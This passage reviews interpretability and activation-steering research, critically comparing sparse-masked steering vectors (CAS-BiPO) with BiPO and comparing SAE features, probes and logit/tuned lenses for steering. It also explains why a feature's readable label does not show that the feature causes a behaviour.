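Doan, Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Causal Activation Steering via Sparse Mediation*, try to make a steering vector more precise by removing most of its entries. Their method, CAS-BiPO, changes the activation to

h′ = h + α(m ⊙ v),

where each entry of the mask m is 0 or 1 and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. If v = (0.6, 0.2, 0.7) and m = (1, 0, 1), only the first and third entries of the activation change. Training adjusts v and m together so that the model prefers responses that show the target behaviour, with a penalty for using more entries. BiPO, the method it extends, trains a vector without a mask.

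Doan and colleagues report that CAS-BiPO keeps 97% to 100% of BiPO's effectiveness while using 10% to 30% of the dimensions. However, 10% to 30% was the training target, and the measured vectors used about 29% to 45%, depending on the behaviour. For power-seeking, the result was almost the same whether the target was 10%, 20% or 30%. In BiPO's own vector for that behaviour, 35% of the entries were already near zero.

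The table gives scores at a steering strength of 2, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Behaviour | BiPO | CAS-BiPO |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 2.94 | 2.86–2.87 |
| Hallucination | 3.84 | 3.73–3.77 |
| Wealth-seeking | 3.98 | 3.96 |

These scores are close enough that efficacy is roughly matched for the three behaviours. However, retaining 97% of the score means retaining less than 97% of the steering effect, because the unsteered model already scores above zero. If the unsteered score for power-seeking were 2, BiPO would raise it by 0.94 and CAS-BiPO by 0.86, about 91% as much. On a fourth task, defence against harmful requests, CAS-BiPO did better than BiPO at a steering strength of 1 and slightly worse at a strength of 2.

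A change that uses fewer dimensions is not necessarily smaller. The vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same Euclidean length, although the first changes one entry and the second changes four. Doan and colleagues did not match the lengths of the two methods' vectors, so we can't tell from their results whether CAS-BiPO makes a smaller change by this measure.

The evidence that the selected dimensions cause power-seeking is also weak. Doan and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B at layer 15 and found that a mask covering 26.7% of the dimensions accounted for 94.3% of the activation change at layer 16. But the residual stream carries whatever steering adds at layer 15 into layer 16, so the dimensions that were changed should differ most there even if they have no special role in power-seeking. A better test would copy the values of the selected dimensions from one unsteered run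 into another and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

The theory predicts that leaving out irrelevant dimensions reduces side effects, assuming the mask selects the right dimensions. The main experiments measure the target behaviours but not unrelated abilities.

### SAE features and simpler vectors

People can search SAE features by label, so SAEs seem to offer a more direct way to target a concept. In 2024, Anthropic demonstrated the idea with a version of Claude that kept talking about the Golden Gate Bridge. But in AxBench, a large 2025 benchmark, even simple baselines steered better than SAEs. As Goyal and Daumé point out, AxBench's task was to mention a concept even when this made no sense in the response, so its results provide little evidence about specificity.

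*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared SAEs, linear probes, steering vectors and two "lens" methods on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one and converts it into a score for each word. The tuned lens adds a learned correction. To steer with a lens, the researchers raised the score of a word such as "coffee", then converted the scores back into an activation.

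The researchers used ten simple topics and 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a holiday. An intervention succeeded if the chosen word or phrase appeared in the model's next 30 tokens. The researchers plotted success against the relative size of the change, and the text's coherence against success. Readers can therefore compare methods for changes of equal size or at equal success, but not at both together.

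When interventions were the same size, the lenses generally succeeded most often, except on Gemma-2-2B, where ReFT-r1 did better. ReFT-r1 was available only for that model. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger changes to work. At equal success rates, the lenses also kept the text more coherent than most other methods did, and they reached success rates of about 50% and 60% before coherence fell noticeably. Asking the model to discuss the topic worked better still and produced more coherent text than any steering method.

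The test favours the lenses because it rewards producing a particular word, and the lenses directly raise that word's score. They are less suitable for broader behaviours. For example, the researchers could not use the logit lens to make a model answer in French, because no single token represents the whole language. No steering method did consistently well across models on French, religious language and gendered language. The coherence test covers only the quality and relevance of the steered text, so it can't detect damage to the model's other abilities.

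SAEs had a further disadvantage in this set-up because they don't reproduce activations perfectly. Passing an activation through an SAE changes it even before anyone edits a feature. For example, if the original is (10, 0) and the SAE returns (9, 1), the unintended change has length 1.41. Adding only the edited feature's direction to the original activation would avoid this error and could make SAEs perform better at small sizes.

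Newer work has not clearly reversed these results. Goyal and Daumé left SAEs out of their 2026 comparison. They cited evidence that SAEs steer less well than simpler vectors, can reduce the model's general ability, and often lack a clear feature for important concepts such as refusal. An SAE may still be useful when it contains a feature that matches the target and researchers have tested that feature's effects.

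### Why a readable label does not identify a cause

People or language models usually label an SAE feature by looking at texts in which it is active and inferring what those texts have in common. The label can be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found features labeled "references to coffee" that sometimes represented beans or coffee beans. Raising such a feature only sometimes made the model mention coffee.

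A feature can have an accurate label even if the model doesn't use it to produce the target behaviour. Suppose the first entry of an activation is 1 whenever the text has mentioned coffee, and the second raises the probability that the next word will be "coffee". A feature that reads the first entry could have an accurate label, but changing only that entry would not make the model write "coffee" if later layers ignore it.

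Bhalla and colleagues' measurements suggest that something similar may happen in real models. The SAE feature directions were nearly perpendicular to the lens directions, even when both interventions succeeded. They were somewhat closer to the directions for probes and steering vectors. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs, probes and steering vectors tend to represent the text so far, while the lenses represent the next word. The probes classified every training and test example correctly but steered poorly, which is further evidence that reading a concept and controlling it can require different directions.

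Successful steering also does not show that the steered part of an activation explains the model's ordinary behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that a steering vector can change a part that has the same value for every possible input, like the dormant unit in the network with three hidden units. The vector may still be useful for controlling the model, but a part that never varies cannot explain any difference in what the model ordinarily does.

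To test whether a feature is a cause, researchers have to suppress or patch it and observe the result. In one experiment, replacing Texas features with California ones changed the model's answer as predicted, so the experiment tested the features' effect on the answer as well as their labels. Such tests can still give false positives.
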